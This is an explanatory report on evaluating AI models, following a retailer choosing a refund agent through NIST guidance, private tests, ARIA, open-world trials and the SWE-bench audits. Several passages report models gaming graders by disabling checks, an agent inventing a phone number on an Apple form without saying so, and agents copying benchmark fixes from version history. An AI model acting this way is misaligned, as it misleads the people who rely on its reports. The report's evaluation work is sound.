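To keep results comparable, the Network separates how evaluators grade answers from how models produce them. Grading should always be the same for every model. Instructions and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because instructions that suit one model may work badly with another. The retailer will adjust its instructions to whichever model it buys, so it should adjust them to a similar extent for each candidate before comparing the models. It should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. It should also make these adjustments on one set of tasks and compare the models on another, because the adjusted instructions may work only on the tasks used to develop them.

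For external validity, the test should use the same reasoning effort, tools and time limits that the retailer can use for real refunds. A supplier's published score may come from a setting that costs too much to use for every refund.

Cost limits how much the retailer can test. If it runs 114 tasks five times on each of three models, it has to pay for and grade 1,710 conversations. It could instead run each task once, then repeat the tasks only for models still in contention. The French institute similarly recommends starting with light tests to see whether a longer investigation is worthwhile.

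### Decide whether a machine should grade the answers

The Network wants evaluators to decide deliberately whether to use automatic grading, and to consider whether it would distort the construct being measured. If they use it, they should compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample.

Suppose staff read 100 refund conversations, of which the scoring program passed 85. Staff fail ten of those 85 because the agent never asked the customer for confirmation, and they pass two that the program failed because of a wrong answer key. The program and the staff agree on 88 conversations, but the pass rate falls from 85% to 77%. Ten of the 12 disagreements come from one rule that the program doesn't check. The retailer can add a check for that rule and repeat the comparison.

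An agent can also exploit weaknesses in the scoring program, which NIST calls grader gaming. In coding tests, NIST has seen models disable the checks in the code or add logic that works only for the test. A refund agent might learn to produce the record changes the program checks for while telling the customer something false.

Full transcripts help with both problems. The Princeton researchers had a language model check τ-bench transcripts against a set of rules, quote its evidence and rate how serious each violation was. Incorrect charges or refunds, which matter a great deal to the retailer, were the most common violation across all the models. An overall accuracy score would not have shown this. The checking model can make mistakes, so staff would still have to verify a sample of its findings.

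### Reject the benchmark or supplement it

GSM8K is tempting here because it is well known, cheap to run, and easy to grade. Refunds do involve arithmetic, and the retailer's engineers could score all three models by the end of the day.

To find out how much the arithmetic matters, the team reviews 200 refunds that the company later had to correct. Staff had miscalculated the amount in eight cases and misapplied the policy in 130. A model might make different mistakes, but the review gives the team little reason to expect arithmetic to separate the candidates. GSM8K puts all the numbers in the question, whereas the refund agent has to look up the price and work out which discount applied. GSM8K's problems are also at grade-school level, so three strong models will probably all score near the top.

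GSM8K could still eliminate a model that cannot do basic arithmetic. But its answers have leaked into at least one model's training data, so a pass is weak evidence that a model can do it. The team rejects GSM8K and writes 20 calculations based on past orders with changed prices. These take a morning to prepare and also test whether the model can find the right numbers.

The team keeps τ²-bench for the first decision, to drop any model that scores far behind the others. It needs other evidence to choose between models that score within a few points of each other, and still more before it lets any model pay refunds on its own. The Network similarly recommends using automated tests as a baseline or first screen, together with regular human review.

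### Start from the objective and combine several methods

AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a draft with a wider scope, which NIST published in August 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

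The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights lists the stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation states its objectives before deciding what to measure and how. The finished assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks". NIST uses "blocks" to mean the parts of the assessment that relate to the concepts of interest.

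For the retailer, one block might be correct payment and another might be customers' understanding of the outcome. The events could include a run of τ²-bench and a supervised trial with real customers. Both would provide data on correct payment, and if their results differed, the team would have to find out why before letting the model pay refunds on its own. The retailer would still have to judge whether each event is a good test, but the method makes it harder to choose a benchmark first and then invent an objective to suit it.

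### Criticism of NIST's draft

In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups say the draft gives too little help with choosing the objective. NFHA applied the draft to its own test, in which it asked language models to recommend houses to potential buyers. It looked for racial bias and steering, which means guiding buyers towards or away from areas because of their race. NFHA concluded that the most important choices came at the start, when evaluators decide what to measure. An evaluator who never lists discrimination as a concern can follow every later practice and still miss it.

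The groups want Practice 1.1 to cover two kinds of discrimination in high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment means a system gives different outputs for otherwise identical inputs from different groups of people. Disparate impact means its outcomes are worse for some groups of people. Under Practice 1.2, evaluators would have to record whether a benchmark can detect such differences.

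τ²-bench does not test for disparate treatment or disparate impact. The refund retailer could test for disparate treatment by sending the same request under names associated with different ethnic groups. To test for disparate impact, it would have to compare refusal rates across those groups among real customers, and a difference might have several causes.

NFHA's experience also supports the advice on grading. It used automatic scoring, but its staff found invented content and faulty prompt templates only when they read the raw data. NFHA warns that a supplier may withdraw the language model that does the grading, which would break the whole test. The letter shows that these problems occur but gives no figures on how often. Some of the letter's requests go beyond what NIST can achieve with this document, because organisations can ignore voluntary guidance even if it describes a practice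 as mandatory.

The groups also want lawyers and compliance staff to help set the objective. NIST wrote its draft mainly for technical staff, who may not know which differences in treatment are illegal. At the retailer, the people who handle complaints could add knowledge that lawyers and engineers would lack, such as which refusals customers dispute most often.

The Box Commons, a small organisation that promotes safety credentials for AI agents, objects in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the draft treats evaluation as a single event. It wants guidance on how often to repeat a test and what should prompt a new one. The organisation stands to benefit from more testing, but the retailer does face this problem, because its supplier may update the model and its managers may change the refund policy. After either change, the retailer would have to check again that the agent applies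 the policy correctly. A new policy might also make τ²-bench a worse match.

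## The case for testing on one's own work

The refund retailer can use τ²-bench to drop weak models, but it can't tell from the scores which remaining model will apply its own policy best. Many practitioners think a team can learn this only by testing the models on its own work. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), an article for software developers, recommends using public benchmarks to narrow the choices and a team's own tests to make the final decision.

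Microsoft gives two main reasons for companies to test models on their own work. Developers train models with popular benchmarks in mind, so scores can rise faster than performance on a company's own tasks. Each company also gives a model different instructions, tools and documents, which affect how well the model works. Microsoft's article contains no measurements, but the experiments on practising for MMLU and GSM8K support the first reason.

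Microsoft suggests starting with five to ten common tasks, leaving out any that every model would pass or every model would fail. The team gives each model the same tasks, instructions and tools, and compares correctness, cost and consistency. It repeats the test when the model or the surrounding software changes. Ten refund requests would be enough to show that a model can't work with the retailer's order system, but choosing between two good models takes a larger test.

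### Building a private evaluation

A private evaluation uses unpublished test items, often from a team's own records. A retailer with thousands of past requests, for example, should draw its test cases from them at random. If staff pick the examples, they will mostly pick the strange disputes they remember.

A random sample may contain too few of the rarer requests. If refunds to gift cards make up 2% of requests, a sample of 500 will have about ten. The retailer can include 50 instead and give each one a fifth of the usual weight in the overall score.

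Old conversations are hard to use for testing an agent because the customer was replying to an employee. If the agent asks a different question, the record may not contain an answer. The retailer can give the agent the whole file and test only its decision, or have a second model play the customer using facts from the file, as in τ-bench. Either way, the retailer should remove personal details first.

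Past staff decisions are a poor answer key, since staff sometimes misapply the policy. Two people who know the policy well should decide each case separately and then discuss their disagreements. If they can't agree, the policy may be unclear, and the retailer should fix it before counting the case against a model.

A good explanation is harder to define than a correct payment amount. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models and found that 14 had worked on turning vague goals into specific criteria. One participant redefined "useful" as "saves money or improves quality". Another, who worked on an educational platform, listed what he liked and disliked in the model's output and turned the list into grading criteria. The retailer's complaints staff could do the same with old refusal messages.

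A language model can apply such criteria to hundreds of explanations, but the retailer first has to compare its grades with people's. Overall agreement is not enough, because a grader that passes almost everything will agree with staff whenever most explanations are good. Suppose the grader passes 95% of the explanations that staff consider good and 40% of those they consider bad. If it passes 85% of a new set, and makes errors at the same rates there, the true share of good explanations is about

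(0.85 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 82%.

The correction is small here, but a lenient grader also understates progress. If the true share rose by ten points, this grader's pass rate would rise by only 5.5 points. Three of the 19 participants actively used language models as graders. One who decided against it objected that he couldn't trace how such a "black box" reached its judgement.

Finally, the retailer should reserve some cases for the final comparison. It might use 300 to improve the agent's instructions and reserve 200. The people writing the instructions shouldn't see the reserved cases, and the retailer should replace them from time to time, because each decision based on them makes them a less independent check. Keeping the cases from the supplier is harder. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the retailer relies on a contract that forbids the supplier from storing the requests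 or training on them.

### How much a small test can show

If a model passes a share p of n randomly drawn cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The table shows what this means for a model that passes 80% of the cases.

| Cases | Passed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 72% to 88% |
| 500 | 400 | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 78% to 82% |

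With ten cases, the formula would give an upper limit above 100%, so the first row uses Wilson's method, which works better for small samples. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many cases.

These intervals reflect only random sampling error. They don't allow for mistakes in the answer key or for differences between requests in July and those in the weeks after Christmas.

Comparing two models on the same cases is more efficient, because the retailer can ignore the cases that both pass or both fail. Suppose one model passes and the other fails on 50 of the 500 cases, and model B wins 33 of those. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence for model B, although its overall lead is only 3.2 points. With ten cases, one model would have to win at least six and lose none to provide similar evidence.

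### Pilots and monitoring

A test built from past requests may miss new products or new kinds of complaint. The retailer can next run a shadow trial, in which the agent proposes a decision on each incoming request and staff decide as usual without seeing the proposal. Someone then reviews every case where the two differ. At 10,000 requests a month, the trial would take about nine days to cover the 3,000 requests needed for the finance director's decision. It would miss any case where the staff and the agent made the same mistake.

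Customers never see the agent's messages in a shadow trial, so the retailer also needs a pilot in which the agent answers some customers. Seventeen of the 19 participants in the study by van der Maden and colleagues collected feedback from users, often with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. One participant who worked on legal research found such ratings of little use because an answer can go wrong in several ways and the rating doesn't identify which. Some teams added a menu of likely complaints.

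Watching users can also correct developers' assumptions about what counts as a failure. One participant described sessions in which the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted.

After release, complaints alone are an unreliable guide. Schwartz and Waters (2026) warn in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that feedback buttons and incident logs can reveal problems late and suffer from survivorship bias, since people who give up on a system may never report why. The retailer should therefore also check a random sample of refunds. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a weekly check of 100 has an 87% chance of finding at least one error. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is below 10%, so the retailer needs other safeguards against rare mistakes, such as staff approval for large refunds.

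### What practitioners do and where they get stuck

Few teams follow all these steps. The participants interviewed between February and May 2025 worked at organisations ranging from tiny start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. Most used models through a supplier's interface, as the retailer would. Van der Maden and colleagues grouped the participants' work into ten practices.

| Practice | Participants (of 19) |
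|---|---|
| Trying the system out informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with subject experts | 15 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Turning broad goals into criteria | 14 |
| Choosing practical metrics | 14 |
| Making one-off checks reusable | 11 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| Arguing for time and money for evaluation | 10 |

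Some participants consulted leaderboards when choosing a model, but none reported running a full public test suite such as MMLU to evaluate a product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes.

Vibe checks varied in rigour. A designer working on a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like that character, and recorded scores out of ten in a large spreadsheet. A data scientist used quick informal trials to decide what a later, more structured test should cover.

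Earlier researchers tended to treat manual checking as a burden or a stopgap until better metrics were developed. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that it may be a necessary adaptation to language models. Suppliers build models for general use, but each product uses them for a specific purpose. People disagree about what counts as a good answer, and familiar metrics often fail to match users' experience. New evaluation tools also take time to learn.

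People will probably keep disagreeing about what makes a good answer, but better tools could reduce the need for manual checking. The interviews can't show that informal checks lead to better decisions, because participants described their own work and nobody compared their judgements with later results. In the retailer's case, the argument is convincing for tone, which someone has to read and judge, but much weaker for payments.

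Even good evidence can leave a team unsure what to do. Seventeen participants had trouble turning results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. A young Black woman told one team that its chatbot seemed patronizing. The team accepted this but could not tell from her comment whether the cause was the instructions, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies.

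Numbers could be just as unhelpful. One participant's team scored groundedness, or how well the customer's documents supported each answer. She asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5 and whether it would withdraw the product over bad scores, but got no clear answer. A low score may come from the model, its settings, the instructions or the documents it retrieves, and these can affect one another. The retailer can narrow down the cause by scoring each step of a refund separately.

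Van der Maden and colleagues recommend deciding during design what each part of the system might get wrong and what the team could then change. They also advise teams to record what worked and to change one thing at a time. But changing one thing at a time can miss improvements, because two parts may improve only if the team changes them together, and a test of 100 cases will usually be too small to detect a three-point improvement.

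### Evaluation beyond fixed tests

A private evaluation built from old requests is still a fixed test, even if its tasks are closer to the job. NIST's ARIA programme adds people to the evaluation. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for finding out about television series, planning meals or planning trips.

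The pilot tested applications at three levels. In model testing, evaluators sent prompts from a fixed list, such as a request for hamburger recipes suitable for someone with a nut allergy. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by revealing how a series ended. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose and then answered questions about the experience. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones, with plot spoilers representing private or dangerous information.

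Experts labelled the conversations, and NIST combined their labels with the testers' answers to produce risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST (2025) gives three examples.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, but the differences within each row are informative. Of the testing levels, testing with fixed prompts revealed the least risk in applications A and B but the most in C, so an evaluator who used only one level would have missed some of the risk.

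Users and experts also differed in field testing of the meal planner, where users' answers gave a score of 2.03 and expert labels gave 3.56. The two scores come from different questions, but one possible reason for the gap is that users overlook some mistakes. In 111 of their 964 risk assessments, the experts couldn't determine whether the application had broken a rule.

The pilot used seven applications and stand-in tasks, so it can't establish whether a higher score means more harm in real use. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA is not a certification programme. NIST has since listed a planning manual for evaluations in the same style.

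Schwartz and Waters, who helped write NIST's plan for ARIA, want to observe many more users. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) is developing a system in which thousands of remote participants carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI products. Participants report how they used the answers, worked around them or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions cover the same scenarios. People and a language model label both sets of records using the same criteria. FRAME plans to publish indicators from the results, such as how much rework a product causes.

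This design could address a weakness of τ²-bench, whose simulated customers may be more orderly than real ones. If a refund agent succeeded in 90% of scripted sessions but only 75% of sessions with people, the retailer would know that the scripted result was too high. However, people acting out a refund have none of their own money at stake. Schwartz and Waters describe FRAME's design and intended uses, so the case for it still depends on whether its indicators predict results in companies that did not take part.

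*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying a few long tasks closely, usually in real settings. People may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators read the logs of what it did. In the first experiment, the researchers asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store.

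In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and once because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app and the rest to repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

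An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would have recorded a success. But the researchers learned from the logs that the agent had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms without telling them. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing. A refund agent might likewise invent a missing detail and still complete the task, and the retailer would discover the invention only by reading the conversation.

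The method can also show what agents cannot yet do. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a follow-up to this work, lists lack of creativity and judgement among the current limitations of research agents.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations can't reliably rank models, because results may vary more between runs than between agents. One success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. The logs can also be very long, and reviewers may miss important events. The researchers recommend publishing the logs, recording every human intervention and reporting the cost. The retailer could use a closely observed trial to discover new kinds of failure, then add examples to its private evaluation to measure how common they are.

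### When a private score becomes public

The main objection to private evaluations is that outsiders cannot check them. This matters little if the retailer uses its test to choose its own model, but much more if a company publishes a private score to persuade others.

OpenAI's Expert-SWE is one private benchmark from 2026, and Ganhotra describes others. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported scores on an internal coding evaluation and compared them only with its previous model's. In May, the coding-tool company Cursor prominently reported scores on its own CursorBench when it announced Composer 2.5. Ganhotra argues that companies should publish an audit trail for private benchmarks as well as public ones.

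These scores may be accurate, but a buyer choosing between two suppliers needs results for both suppliers' models on tasks that neither chose to its own advantage.

The same conflict of interest can arise inside a company. One participant in van der Maden and colleagues' interviews said that early in a project, teams focus on making the best case for their idea, and user evaluations matter only as far as they advance it. If the retailer's agent team writes the test and reports the score, the finance director has little more reason to trust the result than an outside buyer would. Someone in another department could keep the 200 reserved cases and run the final comparison.

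### Blind tests by a third party

One reply to the objection is to have an independent organisation run the test and keep the questions secret. NIST's hidden-test programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), has worked this way since it launched in July 2026. NIST invites data providers to supply unpublished data with a task, and model providers to submit models (NIST, 2026). It tests all the models on the same data with the same metrics and plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. Developers can see how their models compare with others'.

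AITE is still small, having launched with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the first tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The retailer could offer its refund cases, but in the first phase NIST will accept only a very limited number of new tests and models. Participation is voluntary, so the models the retailer wants to compare may never appear. NIST's *FAQs* also caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

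Data and model providers both have to trust NIST with their property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods did too little to keep evaluators' tests confidential when they evaluate private models. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum) announced an attempt by Google DeepMind and several partners to protect both sides.

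According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used unreleased prompts to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and Google DeepMind couldn't see their prompts or the model's responses. The partners ran the model and the test inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even while a program uses it. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated the work, so it has a stake in the pilot's success.

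Keeping a test secret makes it harder for developers to train on it, but also prevents buyers from reading the questions. If a model scored 80% on a hidden set of refund cases, a retailer would still need to know what kinds of request the set contained and which policy applied. The organisers can publish this and explain how they chose and graded the cases without revealing them.

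## Coding: passing tests and producing usable software

Coding offers unusually direct evidence of how far a benchmark score supports a claim about real work. Anyone can read the tasks in a public coding benchmark and rerun its tests, whereas users of a hidden test depend on its organisers' description. Researchers have also asked software project maintainers to review code that passed such public tests.

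### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users report bugs or request features in posts called issues. A programmer who resolves an issue submits a pull request containing a patch (a set of changes to the code) and often new tests. The project's maintainers review the pull request and, if they approve, merge it.

To build the *SWE-bench* benchmark (2023), Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. As *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains, they also ran the tests to confirm that some failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

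The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. A program then runs tests that failed before the original fix, to check whether the patch solves the problem, and tests that already passed, to check whether it breaks anything. The patch must pass all of them.

The tests run quickly and need no human reviewer, so a developer can rerun the benchmark after each change to a model. The benchmark suits the formative objective of finding out whether the new version produces more working fixes for established Python projects. A reader who concludes from a 60% score that the model can handle 60% of real issues also assumes that code which passes the tests resolves the issue, and that maintainers would accept it. An audit of the tasks can check whether the tests match the issue, but someone has to review the code to judge whether it is good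 enough to merge.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench could make models look worse than they were. Some tests accepted only one particular fix, some issues were too vague to show what the tests required, and some tests failed because of the computer's setup. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three judging each one independently. In August 2024 it released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard benchmark to report for new models.

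OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict because they required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

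One task is to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose that doesn't appear in the issue. A model can therefore solve the problem and still fail because it used a different name. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The tests cover all three bugs, although the task description covers only one.

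The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The audit found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, which is still above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If no correct solution could pass those 82, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so the slow progress may have been due as much to faulty tasks as to the models' limits.

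The audit chose tasks that a model had failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct code. But it could have missed many tests that raise scores by accepting wrong code, because models tend to pass tasks with such tests.

OpenAI did find that contamination inflated scores. The original fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of Django introduced the parameter.

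To check more widely whether models had been trained on the benchmark, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out details. Another model judged how much each response revealed, and for the worst cases a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the issue for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on some of the benchmark, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points that added to their scores.

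Contamination also makes strict tests more misleading. A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes the Pylint task, while an equally skilled model that has never seen the fix probably fails. The benchmark then rewards memory, which may change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, when it dropped SWE-bench Verified. It had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The best score on that set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

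OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each one several times and could run the tests and search the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish missing information from information a careful programmer could find. A researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

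OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The reviewers did not examine the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so there may be more faults. OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (the date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*) and named no replacement.

The audit sorted the faults into four categories, which affect scores in different directions.

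| Fault | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct code fails because it differs from the original fix | Lowers it |
| Underspecified prompt | Code fails for lacking something the model had no way to know about | Lowers it |
| Misleading prompt | Code that follows the instructions fails | Lowers it |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete code passes | Raises it |

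The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

Three of the four faults lower scores, but the best model scored too high to have failed every broken task. Its score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault in only about 69 tasks, so lenient tests can't explain all of those passes. The model may have guessed the missing details, remembered the fixes or looked them up.

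Agents were known to look up the solutions to coding benchmark tasks. CAIS found that they could search a project's version history for the fix or download the repaired code, and it blocked both routes in its own tests. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain of Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved at its highest setting. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because models were copying solutions.

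OpenAI had an interest in the audit's outcome. Its Codex tool, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in that index and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points overall and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. But anyone who doubts the audit can inspect the tasks in the public set.

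A team that only needs a ranking can tolerate tasks that every model fails. Fixes that models have memorized or retrieved do more damage to the ranking because some models benefit from them more than others.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Even if every task were free of faults and no model could remember or look up a fix, the score would measure only how often a model's code does what the tests check. Maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions and comes with documentation and tests of its own. Leaving these out is reasonable if the objective is to count working fixes, but not if it is to find out how much of the code a project could use.

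METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first compared passing tests with producing usable software in its *Research Update* (2025). The study covers 18 issues that the maintainers of two large open-source projects had resolved in an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

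All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready, about a third of the time the original work took. The sample is tiny, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and these projects have stricter standards than much other software.

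A second study dealt with several of these weaknesses. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and had them review 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

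Reviewers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to check. They rejected others for not solving the problem or for breaking other code, errors that the tests had missed. The 24 points therefore reflect both flaws in the tests and qualities the tests were not designed to measure. METR also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which a test-based score would largely not measure.

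METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check, it gave them 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. This result can be reconciled with OpenAI's audit because the two asked different questions. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, in tasks chosen because a model struggled with them, while METR looked for correct solutions that the tests had rejected, in three projects. METR's sample was also small enough that its result is consistent with up to about 19% of issues having a valid patch that failed the tests.

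Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current models. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but that trend largely disappeared when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

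Some benchmark builders now try to measure whether maintainers would accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers decided which faults would block a merge. The grading program checks, for example, whether the agent's own tests fail on the original broken code, as they should, and whether the patch changes unrelated files. A language model grades style.

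In one FrontierCode task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, so the patch would pass a test of the output. The maintainer's criteria block the patch because the two parts of a warning could end up in different places if someone later changed the function.

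This is much closer to the question a software team faces, but it also has risks. Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, sells coding agents. It keeps the tasks private, and the evidence that FrontierCode misgrades fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro comes from Cognition's own analysis.

### More code and more released software

After a patch is merged, more steps remain before people can use the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied these later steps using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their activity changed. They used the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI may now use it privately.

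The study covered tools that autocomplete code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Together, they raised the number of commits (recorded sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of releases (published, packaged versions) by 30%. The effect shrinks at most of the steps from writing code to releasing it.

| Output | Effect of autocomplete | Effect of agents working alongside a developer |
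|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each step combines the output of the previous step with human work, such as reviewing and planning. If output at one step grows by a factor A while the human work stays the same, output at the next step grows by

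G = (θAᵖ + 1 − θ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) / σ.

In the formula, θ is how much the step depends on the previous step's output, and σ is how easily that output can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which make p equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 54% more files, compared with the 51% observed. Applying the formula four more times predicts 9% more releases, compared with the 10% observed.

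With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, because people would still have to do everything else. The researchers chose the values to match the same results, so the close fit is not independent confirmation. Agents did better than the formula predicts at several steps, probably because they help with more than writing code. If future agents take over more review and planning, the gap between commits and releases could narrow.

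The researchers then looked at whether people used the new software. The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. Total ratings for new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings in that period grew from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no time to discover more of them, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

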